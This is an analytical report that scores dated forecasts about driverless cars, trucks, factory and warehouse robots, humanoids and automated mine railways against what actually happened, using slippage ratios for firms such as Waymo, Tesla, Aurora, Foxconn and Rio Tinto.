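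Waymo's Phoenix launch was the first miss. Fox News (2018) reported that the service would start that year with no human in the driver's seat. Waymo opened it in December 2018, but with staff behind the wheel on nearly all trips. The forecast was a hit if scored on the launch of a paid service, but driverless service took 28 months instead of the forecast seven, a ratio of 4.0.

In March 2018 Waymo (2018) wrote that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE electric cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) said all of them would be built in the first two years of production. According to Fortune (2018), the cars would start joining Waymo's fleet in 2020. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, announced in *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018) that it would supply up to 62,000 more minivans, starting in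 late 2018.

The two deals covered up to 82,000 vehicles. In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000, or 5% of that number (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If the Jaguars were due by the end of 2021, that plan's slippage ratio is already 2.3.

It seems fairest to score both promises as missed forecasts of how widely the technology would spread, and to record the hedged wording beside the score. Waymo could argue that neither promise, read literally, could fail, because "up to 20,000" is true of any smaller number and the companies called the million daily trips a "potential" figure. But a buyer or city planner would have learned nothing from promises read that way, and both companies surely expected readers to picture something near the stated figures.

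The plan for a million daily trips with 20,000 cars also implied 50 trips per car per day. Waymo's 2026 figures, at least 500,000 rides a week with 4,000 cars, work out to about 18. At that rate, a million daily trips would take about 56,000 cars. The plan was therefore too optimistic about both the number of cars and how many trips each would make.

#### A million rides a week by the end of 2026

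Waymo now has a smaller target with a firmer date. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* reported that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the public should expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. In December 2025, Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025) was less definite, describing the company as "on a path" to that number. Mawakana repeated the firmer forecast in February 2026, this time for paid rides in the United States. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 a week, according to Claims Journal (2026).

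The latest figure for Waymo, from the research firm Sacra, is more than 500,000 trips a week as of 4 November. Waymo will almost certainly miss its 31 December target, because it would have to roughly double its rides in eight weeks after adding about a quarter in the previous nine months.

California's regulator publishes data that can be used to check Waymo's totals, though the data come from Waymo. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, a record but only 8% above April's peak. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, and rides in July and August fell below June's level.

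A shortage of cars explains part of the gap, but perhaps not most of it. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. At the current rate of about 125 rides per car per week, they would provide the promised million rides a week. The extra cars would also need passengers, and Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California between July and September carried no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. One explanation he offers is that the fleet had grown faster than demand.

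Waymo has done better with shorter-term, more modest forecasts. In December 2025 it expected to pass 20 million total rides by the end of the month, and it did. In February 2026 it expected to begin service that year in Nashville, Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas, Washington and Detroit. Service had begun in the first four by October. By Waymo's count, it served 14 cities in September, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's newer forecasts also allow more time. It hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

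Waymo's reported goal of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 matches the number from 2018. If Waymo meets the goal on time, reaching that fleet size will have taken about 117 months, 2.6 times the 45 months forecast. Hyundai, one of its new suppliers, has said it plans to make "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo. That sounds much like Jaguar's plan in 2018, although Waymo now has a working service to use the cars in.

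### Remote assistance

A Level 4 car can stop safely by itself but may need help to continue. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an oddly blocked lane, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks at the car's camera images and answers or suggests a path. The software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the advice. The industry calls this remote assistance, as distinct from remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance. A car can remain at Level 4 on SAE's scale while people advise it, so a "fully autonomous" service may have many people assisting its cars.

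Waymo's cars in California had 161,824 remote assistance stops between July and September, according to Hubbard's figures. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. If it stays flat, Waymo's need for remote staff will grow in proportion to the miles its cars drive, including those without passengers. The numbers are manageable for now. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of around 3,000 cars.

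Averages like these don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software was designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm before they crossed, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

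As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each drive 15 miles in an hour. At the usual rate, they send about 73 requests for help. If the traffic lights fail and each car asks for help every ten minutes, they send 6,000. A company staffed for 73 requests could be overwhelmed just when the city most needs its streets clear. Waymo responded by updating its software so that cars would take account of a regional power failure and cross intersections more decisively.

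The power cut shows that a service can pass the Level 4 test on every ordinary day and still depend on a shared resource that fails for all its cars at once. It does not show that people were secretly driving the cars. Dated promises of "driverless" cars almost never mentioned this dependence. A forecaster judging how fast a fleet can spread should ask how many cars each remote worker can support, both on a normal day and on the worst day.

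### Tesla: one forecaster, 37 dates

The promises in the table came from eight companies, most of which stopped making forecasts after missing their targets. Musk kept forecasting, and made at least 37 dated public forecasts about self-driving Teslas between September 2013 and January 2026, so his record is the best available series by a single interested party.

Of the 37 forecasts, he missed 28, partly met four and met two, and three remain open. One of the four partly met is an October 2024 forecast that Tesla would be producing the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in 2026. It is not due until the end of that year, so it belongs with the open ones for now. That leaves 33 forecasts that have fallen due, of which he met two, or 6%.

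| How far ahead Musk was forecasting | Fallen due | Met | Partly met | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| More than six months | 22 | 0 | 1 | 21 |

The two forecasts that came true were both short-term. In June 2025 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on 28 June, and one made the trip of about 15 miles that month. In January 2026 he said Cybercab production would start in April, and it did, though very slowly. Tesla could also largely arrange both outcomes itself, by choosing a single route and by starting a production line. These forecasts resemble AT&T's forecast about its own equipment more than a forecast that software will drive safely anywhere.

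Elon Musk missed even short-term forecasts for Tesla's self-driving cars. In February 2018 he expected a coast-to-coast drive without anyone touching the controls in "three months, six months at the outside". In September 2025 he expected the company's Austin taxis to have no safety monitors by the end of the year.

Three of the forecasts that have fallen due were partly met, and whether they count as successes depends on how strictly one reads them. Tesla released its Autopilot system for highways in October 2015, about when Musk had said, but it did not drive the 90% of miles he had forecast. In 2022 Tesla gave its "Full Self-Driving" software to every North American buyer, but a driver had to supervise it. Tesla opened a paid taxi service in Austin in June 2025, as promised, but Musk had said it would be "unsupervised" and an employee sat in the passenger seat. Tesla has since renamed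 the software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The older promises would count as met if judged by the product's name alone, even though the software is a Level 2 system.

In most years from 2015 onwards, Musk forecast some version of a car that drives itself without supervision, so one technical misjudgement could explain many of the misses. The count also over-represents statements that journalists thought worth recording. Merging the repeats might leave perhaps half a dozen separate claims, which would make the hit rate uncertain. It would still be true that no forecast more than six months ahead has yet come true as worded.

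Musk's forecasts were no more reliable when he expressed confidence in them. He used "confident" or "certain" in six of the forecasts that have fallen due, and missed all six. In February 2019 he said Teslas would be able to pick up their owners and take them anywhere without intervention that year, and that this was "not a question mark."

#### The robotaxi promise of April 2019

At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Musk said "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". He expected regulators to approve them in some places but not everywhere.

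The sentence promised both a launch and a number. Tesla's paid service first ran cars without a monitor inside in January 2026, in Austin. That was 81 months after the promise, against about 20 months to the end of 2020:

81 ÷ 20.3 = 4.0

Counting from the Austin launch of June 2025, when the cars still carried monitors, would give 3.6. Using Musk's looser remark in the same speech that it might take "a year and three months" would give 5.4. Every reasonable choice of dates gives a figure between about 3.5 and 5.5.

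The million cars have not arrived, so the ratio for spread is at least 4.5. On 4 December 2026, Texas listed 1,958 Tesla vehicles as authorised for driverless use, about 0.2% of a million, and some may not have been carrying passengers.

Musk often named regulators as the main uncertainty, which was fair for some states and most other countries. But Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017, eight years before Tesla opened its service there, so the delay in Texas was due to late software.

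#### Tesla in December 2026

Tesla has moved quickly since January. Its taxis run with no supervisor in the car in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but its San Francisco Bay Area service still has safety drivers. Public Cybercab rides began in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report of the shareholder meeting, puts Tesla's total at 10 million driverless miles. The company's count in October was 3.3 million, so either the fleet grew very fast or the two totals cover different kinds of miles.

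On 10 November Tesla overtook Waymo on the Texas register, with 1,302 vehicles against 1,297. Tesla has added more than 600 since then, though the register counts permits rather than trips. Most of Tesla's service areas are small, and even if each covered its whole metropolitan area, together they would reach about one American in ten. In July 2025 Musk forecast that Tesla would reach half the population by the end of that year.

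Four of Musk's forecasts fall due on 31 December 2026. The forecast that Cybercab production would start in 2026 is almost certain to be met, with more than 1,200 of the cars on the Texas register. It would be the first he has met from more than a year ahead, though he admitted when he made it that he was "a little optimistic with time frames". The other three look likely to be missed. There will not be millions of Teslas driving themselves, and reaching "dozens of major cities" would take several times the present eight. In October Tesla postponed to 2027 its plan to let owners add their cars to the fleet. Of the 37 forecasts, three would then be met, three partly met and 31 missed, a hit rate of 8%.

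At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised system would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that this was a personal forecast rather than company guidance. It is also a claim about capability, since the system could work in a country that does not allow it. In 2028 Musk could cite a few test drives on several continents as success, so anyone scoring the forecast should decide now what would count.

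Musk sounded much more cautious minutes later, when an investor asked about owning a Cybercab. "We have to be careful about the expansion," he said. Tesla's staff can move stuck cars remotely, and he thought it dangerous to let everyone do this. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026), the software that would let owners recover their own cars isn't finished, and Tesla will sell only "a few" Cybercabs in December. Musk now expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of Cybercabs, whereas in 2019 he imagined a network made up largely of customers' cars.

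The cautious remarks are the more useful forecast because they name a specific obstacle that Tesla's engineers know well. The 99% figure comes from a forecaster who has been wrong every time he said he was sure.

### Driverless trucks

Trucks looked easier to automate than taxis because highways have few pedestrians or junctions, and a freight company can run the same route every day. But a loaded truck needs much more distance to stop, so its sensors must detect hazards from further away and its software must act earlier.

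Aurora, the American company that bought Uber's self-driving unit in 2020, changed its launch date twice:

- In July 2021, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it planned to launch driverless freight in late 2023.
- In 2022 it moved the date to the end of 2024.
- In October 2024 it moved the date again, to April 2025.

Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. The slippage ratio is about 1.5 measured from its first statement, about 1.1 from the second, and 1.0 from the third. Aurora's dates became accurate as the launch approached, and Musk's and Waymo's few accurate forecasts were also short-range. A shipper planning three years ahead would have had only Aurora's first date, the least accurate of the three.

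Aurora met the April date, but in May 2025 it agreed to put a person in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which built the trucks, had asked for this because they contained prototype parts. Aurora said that the observer would not drive and that its system did not need one. The software still did all the driving, so the forecast might count as correct on capability, but customers who expected to save the cost of a person in the cab had to wait.

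Driverless trucks have spread slowly. In February 2026 about ten of Aurora's 30 trucks were running on the driverless system, and the company expected to have more than 200 by the end of the year.

Aurora's ratio of 1.5 is better than any car company's in the table, but Aurora is one of the survivors. Its rival TuSimple forecast a run on public roads with nobody in the truck by the end of 2021. It achieved this that December, over 80 miles of Arizona highway at night, but began closing its American business in 2023. Embark, another rival, shut down the same year, and Waymo put its trucking work aside to concentrate on taxis. An average of the launch dates these companies were forecasting in 2021 would have revealed little about the industry, because most of the launches never happened.

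### Were the forecasters late but right?

Driverless cars now provide half a million rides a week, so defenders of the old roadmaps can argue that Ford, Lyft and Musk understood where the technology was going and only got the year wrong. That argument is reasonable and partly correct.

Vendor forecasts were most accurate about capability and launch. The claim that cars would drive themselves in set conditions, with nobody at the wheel, was controversial in 2016 and is now true. People who thought the technology would need many more decades were wrong, and some of them read too much into the failures of 2022 and 2023. Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 200,000 in early 2025 to more than twice that by December. A forecaster who gave up on robotaxis when Cruise shut down would have badly underestimated this growth.

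But most of the companies that correctly predicted the technology did not deliver it themselves. Of the eight in the table, only Waymo runs its own driverless taxi service. Lyft offers driverless rides in Nashville, but in Waymo's cars. A supplier that built parts for Ford's driverless car in 2016, or a city that planned its streets around that car, gained nothing when a different company succeeded elsewhere.

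Forecasts of how widely self-driving cars would be used have been the least accurate. Lyft expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides by 2021, and its co-founder John Zimmer wrote that private car ownership would "all but end" in big American cities by 2025. Waymo's rides equal about 0.2% of the roughly 270 million trips a week that Uber alone arranges worldwide.

The claim that a forecast was "late but right" can't be tested unless it comes with a cut-off, stated in advance, after which a late forecast counts as wrong. Without one, someone who says it about a 2020 forecast in 2026 could say the same in 2040. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own predictions in 2018 to counter the industry's, and he gave years that readers could check.

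Allowing companies twice the time they promised would be generous. Among the car and taxi promises, BMW's Level 3 system would pass under that cut-off, but Cruise's first paid rides, Waymo's Phoenix launch and Tesla's robotaxis would not, because they took between 2.2 and 4 times as long as promised. Aurora's launch would pass easily.

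## Did factories and warehouses automate on the schedule suppliers gave?

Factories have bought robots at roughly the rate the robot makers' trade body forecast, though its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Companies that promised to automate whole jobs or whole factories missed their targets by far more. Much of the difference comes from what the robot has to handle.

### Repeated motions and varied parts

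A conventional factory robot is an arm that a technician programs to move through a fixed series of positions. In spot welding, a clamp holds each car door in the same place, so the arm can weld the same point every time without having to recognise the door. The robot can repeat this thousands of times with no added difficulty, as long as the clamp works.

If the parts arrive loose in a bin, the robot has to find one with a camera, choose where to grip it, notice if it slips and push with the right force. Cables and fabrics are even harder to handle because they change shape when the gripper touches them. A person does all this with little thought, but engineers have to program or train the robot to do each step.

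The robot arm is often the smaller part of the cost of a working system. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, estimated in its *Executive Summary* (2013) that software, other equipment and engineering bring the total to about three times the cost of the robot. Müller (2023) wrote in *World Robotics 2023* that the need for skills such as machine vision and process design often stops smaller firms from adopting robots at all.

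Robots have clustered where the work is repetitive. In 2012 the American car industry had 1,091 robots for every 10,000 employees, while all other American manufacturers had 76. In China the figures were 213 and about 11.

Linking many robots together also makes a line less reliable. Suppose a line has 50 automated stations with no parts stored between them, and each station is independently stopped 1% of the time. All 50 run at once only 0.99^50, or about 61%, of the time. A worker who sees a crooked part and straightens it prevents one of those stops.

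### Foxconn's million robots

Terry Gou, founder of the Taiwanese iPhone assembler Foxconn, announced a plan to use more robots in a speech in Shenzhen at the end of July 2011. Tom's Hardware's *One Million Robots to Take Over Jobs of Foxconn Workers*, which relied on China's state news agency, reported that the company had 10,000 robots and planned to have 300,000 the next year and a million in three years.

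Reports differ on how firm the promise was. Foxconn confirmed parts of the speech but would not say how much automation it was aiming for, according to domain-b's *Foxconn to deploy over 1 million robots* (2011). According to Fortune's *Foxconn to build an empire of robots* (2011), Gou "hoped" to build a million robots, though the article also relayed a report that robots would replace 500,000 workers within three years. A year after the speech, MIT Technology Review (2012) described the plan as "up to" one million robots.

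Anyone could have checked Foxconn's plan against the size of the robot industry. The company needed 290,000 more robots to reach its target for 2012, and robot makers sold 159,346 worldwide that year. Foxconn planned to build its own robots, called Foxbots, which IFR did not count, but it would still have had to produce more than all the established makers combined. *The Road to Million Army of Robots* (劉, 2013) quoted the Taiwanese roboticist Ren C. Luo, who thought Gou was moving in the right direction but at the wrong speed. The article also warned that varied and customised products would make workers hard to replace.

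Fortune (2016) reported that Foxconn had deployed about 40,000 Foxbots by the end of 2016. That was 4% of its million-robot target, more than two years after the deadline. By Müller's figures, China as a whole did not pass a million working industrial robots until 2021. Unless that count leaves out a great many Foxbots, Foxconn's slippage ratio is above 3.

The robots Foxconn did install may have replaced many workers. In May 2016 a local official in Kunshan said that robots had let one factory cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000, according to Fortune. The official ran publicity for the district, and some of the cuts could reflect weaker orders. But even if robots caused only half the cuts, they replaced 30,000 workers at one site.

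Gou's forecast for Foxconn, like AT&T's target for virtualising its network, concerned the company's own spending on equipment. AT&T could buy software that already did the job, but Foxconn needed robots that could assemble small, fiddly products whose design changes often, and nobody sold them.

### Tesla takes robots out

Elon Musk wanted Tesla's Model 3 production line to run with almost no workers. In 2016 he argued that people on a line would slow it to "people speed". In August 2017 Tesla forecast that it would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year.

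Tesla forecast in mid-2017 that it would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year, but it made 2,425 in the entire last quarter. It moved the date to March 2018 and then to June, and made 5,000 in the last week of June. Reaching that rate took about 11 months against a forecast of five, a slippage ratio of 2.2.

Tesla reached its production target partly by removing automation. Musk told CBS News in April 2018 that the company had got rid of a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" at the factory, and he agreed that robots had slowed production in some cases. Days later he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", and that the mistake was his. He later described a robot that kept failing to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs because the material was soft. In June Tesla added an assembly line in a tent outside the factory that used far more manual work.

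Tesla kept its welding robots. Its trouble with automation was mostly in final assembly and battery production, where parts are more varied and often flexible. Tesla met its weekly output forecast six months late, but its forecast of a line without people did not come true.

### The trade body's numbers

IFR's yearly report, *World Robotics*, forecasts how many industrial robots factories will install about three years later. IFR is an interested party, since its members include the robot makers and its presidents have come from companies such as KUKA and ABB. According to IFR's *Introduction* (2019), the forecasts combine economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading manufacturers, large users and national associations.

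The table sets eight of these forecasts beside the installations that IFR later reported. Most come from IFR's own documents:

- the 2013 summary
- the slides for IFR (2016)
- IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019)
- IFR's *World Robotics 2022* (2022)

Tobe (2015), in *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018*, and Manufacturing AUTOMATION reported the 2015 and 2018 forecasts. Two figures are calculated from growth rates. In 2014 IFR expected sales of just over 200,000 robots that year and growth of about 12% a year after that. In 2017 IFR forecast 1.7 million new robots by 2020, and Computer & Automation gave the growth rate as over 15% a year.

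| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast | Reported later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | 191,800 | 304,000 | −37% |
| 2014 | 2017 | about 281,000 | 400,000 | −30% |
| 2015 | 2018 | about 400,000 | 423,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | 391,000 | +6% |
| 2017 | 2020 | about 520,000 | 394,000 | +32% |
| 2018 | 2021 | about 630,000 | 526,000 | +20% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 583,520 | 553,000 | +6% |
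| 2022 | 2025 | 690,000 | about 601,000 | +15% |

The forecasts missed by an average of 19%. The errors nearly cancel out because the first three forecasts were too low and the last five too high. IFR seems to have projected recent growth forward. In 2013, after a year of falling sales, it expected 6% growth a year and did not foresee the boom in China. In 2017 and 2018, during that boom, it expected about 15%, but a trade war and a pandemic followed.

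It still did much better than a forecast that repeated the latest yearly total. That forecast would have been too low every time, by 34% on average.

The 2013 forecast was too low partly because IFR's Chinese figures at the time left out robots made in China, while later ones include them. But the forecast for 2016 was also about 20% too low for Europe and 15% too low for the Americas, where that change doesn't apply. IFR also revises its totals. It first reported about 381,000 installations for 2017, in its *Foreword* (2018), and now gives 400,000.

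IFR both forecasts robot installations and measures the outcomes, using figures from robot makers. It counts a robot as installed once the maker ships it, so some of those counted may still be in storage. But makers would find it hard to inflate the totals for long, and IFR would probably not have published its 2020 figures if it were trying to make its forecasts look accurate.

IFR's 2017 forecast was 32% too high for robot installations in 2020, but it was close on the number of robots in operation that year. IFR forecast 3,053,000, and the later figure was about 3.0 million. Strong sales in 2017 and 2018 made up for the weak years that followed. The forecast was still a poor guide for a robot maker planning its 2020 production.

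IFR was less reliable about new kinds of work. In 2016 it wrote that collaboration between people and robots "will have a breakthrough" by 2019. In its 2022 slides, it described the same trend as "steadily developing".

Recent forecasts have also been lowered. Müller wrote in 2023 that robot installations would pass 700,000 in 2026. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 for that year and 806,000 for 2029.

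### Amazon's ten years

Amazon builds robots for its own warehouses. In May 2019 Scott Anderson, who ran robotics fulfilment there, told reporters touring a Baltimore warehouse that a fully automated warehouse was at least ten years away.

In the summer of 2019, Amazon had about 200,000 warehouse robots and roughly 650,000 employees. It announced its millionth robot in July 2025, and at the end of that year it employed more than 1.5 million people, including office staff. The number of robots grew about fivefold while the workforce more than doubled, so the ratio rose from about one robot for every three employees to about two for every three.

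Most of those robots do the repeatable part of the job. They drive along marked floors, lift a set of shelves and carry it to a person, who picks out the item. Picking is difficult because Amazon sells millions of different things. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, and said the robot could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of items in its warehouses. When Vulcan can't move an item, a person takes over.

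Anderson's forecast could be proved wrong before May 2029 but can't be confirmed until then. About 91 of its 120 months have passed. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that internal Amazon documents set a goal of automating 75% of the company's operations and avoiding the hiring of more than 160,000 American workers by 2027. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. Even if Amazon met that goal, people would still work in its warehouses, so the forecast is likely to hold.

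Amazon's caution doesn't prove it was a more honest forecaster than Foxconn. Anderson was answering a question about jobs, and a distant date reassured workers and politicians. Amazon also wasn't selling its warehouse robots, so it had no reason to impress buyers.

### Optimus

Tesla announced a humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021. A robot with two arms and two legs could in theory do any job a person does in a building designed for people. It would not need clamps and special equipment, but it would need the abilities that such equipment lets fixed robots do without.

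| Musk's or Tesla's statement | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production could begin in 2023 | Missed |
| June 2024 | Limited production in 2025, with over 1,000 robots working at Tesla | Missed; in January 2026 Musk said they were not yet doing material work in its factories |
| Mid-2024 | Possible production for other companies in 2026 | Tesla reports no Optimus revenue |
| April 2026 | Production to start in late July or August 2026 | Tesla was still bringing up the line in December |
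| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Open |

If Tesla built a first robot on its new line in August 2026, the ratio for the start of production is about 2.5. Musk has kept giving dates a year or two away, as he did for driverless cars.

The latest date for Optimus depends on the supply of parts. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December that suppliers can't make enough chips to scale up the robot. He plans a Tesla chip factory, but it is due to reach volume production in late 2028, a year after the robots. Tesla could build early robots with chips it buys, so both dates are possible, but only if "at scale" means a modest number of robots. Musk also said that almost every component is new and that scaling up production is far harder than designing the robot. When a questioner pointed out that a million robots would need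 many millions of precision gears, he named no supplier.

Tesla designed its line in Fremont, California, to eventually make up to a million robots a year. Factories worldwide installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025.

Demonstrations have been a poor guide to what robots can do on their own. A person was controlling Tesla's Optimus robot in a January 2024 video of it folding a shirt, and viewers spotted the operator's gloved hand making the same movements at the edge of the picture. People also remotely controlled many of the robots that chatted with guests at a Tesla event that October.

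### Brooks's objections and the robots at work

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) forecasts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has built humanoid robots since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body to factories. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since he co-founded Robust.AI, whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for some of the same work.

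He objects that makers' videos mostly show robot hands pinching slowly, and never show a robot handling several small objects at once with its fingers. He also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to teach their robots the wrong thing.

He argues that the danger to people nearby rises roughly with the cube of a walking robot's weight, so a robot twice as heavy would be about eight times as dangerous. Lighter robots are safer but can't carry much or hold up an elderly person. Ordinary industrial robots have an emergency stop button that cuts the power, but a balancing robot without power may fall on someone.

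He also lists practical limits, such as batteries that last minutes and robots that can't recharge themselves or get up after a fall. These objections are becoming outdated faster than his others. In 2025 the Chinese maker UBTech showed a humanoid that swaps its own battery, and several makers have shown robots that stand up again unaided.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoid robots, said in 2023 that its first customers would receive its robot, Digit, in 2024. It met that date when GXO, a logistics company, began paying for Digit in a Georgia warehouse in June 2024. Brooks's January 2026 claim that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work therefore went too far. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed a contract for Digit in February 2026, after a trial of about a year.

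One of the best measurements comes from BMW, a customer with no obvious reason to exaggerate. It said in early 2026 that robots from the American company Figure had moved more than 90,000 parts over about 1,250 hours at BMW's South Carolina plant, or about 72 parts an hour.

These are among the easier factory jobs. Digit moved plastic boxes of known sizes in an area separated from people, and Figure's robots placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Neither deployment tests Brooks's forecast about hands, and the barriers around Digit support his point about safety. The deployments do show that a humanoid can earn money before it has humanlike dexterity.

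Many makers agree with him about the hype. Brooks quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which Agility's technology chief said the company had been working out how to make a humanoid that "does useful work". Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gives later dates than Musk. In January 2026 it said its Atlas robots would start sorting parts at its Georgia factory in 2028 and move to assembly by 2030.

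Forecasts of how widely robots will spread are the hardest to believe. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, whereas the world's factories have 5 million industrial robots after half a century of sales. IFR (2026) reported that makers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

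Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to drift, as the meaning of "self-driving" did. He thinks makers will replace legs with wheels and hands with simple grippers but keep the name.

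## Did automated railways, mines, ports and power networks arrive when promised?

Most automated railways, mines, ports and power networks arrived late, often taking about twice as long as forecast, though several have worked well since. Mines and private railways ought to be the easiest places to automate, because one company owns the site, decides who may enter and sends its vehicles along the same routes for years, advantages that robotaxi companies did not have. Even so, the mining group Rio Tinto took more than ten years to get the driverless ore trains it had expected within five.

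Suppliers set few of the well-known dates in these industries. In the table, only Caterpillar, which makes mining trucks, was forecasting its own product. Rio Tinto was a buyer, though it also had reason to impress investors. The European and British dates are official targets, which governments sometimes set to make an industry move faster. The scoring rules are the same as for the driverless-car promises.

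| Who and when | What they forecast | Due | What happened | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Tinto (buyer), June 2008 | Driverless trains on most of its Pilbara track | June 2013 | Full operation in December 2018 | 2.1 |
| Rio Tinto (buyer), early 2012 | The same system, complete | 2015 | December 2018 | 1.8 |
| Rio Tinto (buyer), October 2017 | The same system, in service | Late 2018 | December 2018 | 1.0 |
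| Caterpillar (supplier), July 2008 | Driverless trucks in service at mines | 2010 | First commercial fleets in 2013 | About 2 |
| European Commission (government), July 2009 | 10,000 km of track with common train control | 2015 | 4,100 km in late 2016; 12,400 km at the end of 2024 | Between 1.2 and 2.4 |
| European Commission (government), July 2009 | 25,000 km of the same | 2020 | Not reached | At least 1.5 |
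| British government, March 2011 | Smart meters throughout Great Britain | 2019 | 71% of meters at the end of 2025 | At least 1.8 |
| Mining analysts, 2025 | Nearly 5,000 driverless haul trucks worldwide | 2030 | 5,684 by July 2026 | Below 0.2 |

### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Rio Tinto mines iron ore in the remote Pilbara region of Western Australia and hauls it to the coast in trains about 2.4 km long. It announced in *Mine of the future* (2008) that "intelligent" trains, drills and trucks would be operational there that year. In June, Rio Tinto (2008) approved US$371 million for the trains and set a more cautious schedule, with driverless operation on most of 1,300 km of track within five years.

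By then trains had already made 126 journeys under automatic control on one stretch of line. A lenient reading of "operational" could include those journeys and count the January statement as correct, but a strict reading would require a loaded train to run without a driver. That first happened in July 2018, which gives a ratio of 11.

Rio Tinto missed the five-year schedule too, and in early 2012 it published another. *Rio Tinto invests US$518 million in autonomous trains for Pilbara iron ore*, a report on the trade site Mining.com, gave 2014 as the date for the first driverless train and 2015 for the whole system. Testing began in 2014 and dragged on. According to Fox Business' *Rio Tinto Steams Ahead With First Driverless Ore Train*, software problems in early 2016 delayed the work again and led the company to lower its production target. In October 2017 a train covered about 100 km without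 a driver, and Rio Tinto said it would bring the system into service in late 2018.

Rio Tinto met that date. Briginshaw reports in *Rio Tinto completes Pilbara automation* that the safety regulator approved the system in May 2018 and that driverless trains were covering 45% of the daily distance on the network by October. The company declared the project complete on 28 December, although a few trains still had drivers. Like those of the truck company Aurora, Rio Tinto's forecasts became accurate only when about a year or less remained.

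The system, AutoHaul, came from the Italian signalling company Ansaldo STS. Computers drive the trains, while staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, set each route and watch through cameras. The public can cross the railway at 42 level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*.

Rio Tinto expected trains to run 6% faster on average because software brakes and accelerates more evenly than drivers do. In 2017, when drivers were still on board, it said the technology had already cut more than an hour from an average journey, or 2 to 3% of a round trip of about 40 hours. Ending crew changes may matter more, since trains no longer stop for them and *Rio Tinto rolls out 'world's biggest robot' in Pilbara* reports that the company saves almost 1.5 million km a year of road travel to take drivers to and from trains. These figures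 all come from Rio Tinto, the buyer.

The project cost US$940 million, about 2.5 times the 2008 budget and 1.8 times the 2012 one. The schedule slipped by similar ratios, as one might expect if engineers' time was a large part of the cost. A buyer who had allowed for twice the promised schedule but not twice the budget would still have run short of money.

In May 2024 a driverless train hit stationary, loaded wagons and derailed, Mining Weekly reported in *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. Nobody was hurt. One accident can't show whether driverless trains are safer than those with drivers, especially on a network where trains cover more than eight million km a year.

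### Driverless haul trucks

A haul truck carries rock from the digger to a crusher or waste heap. The driverless version follows a course engineers mapped with GPS, and a central system tracks the position, speed and direction of every vehicle in the area. A robotaxi has to work most of this out from its own sensors.

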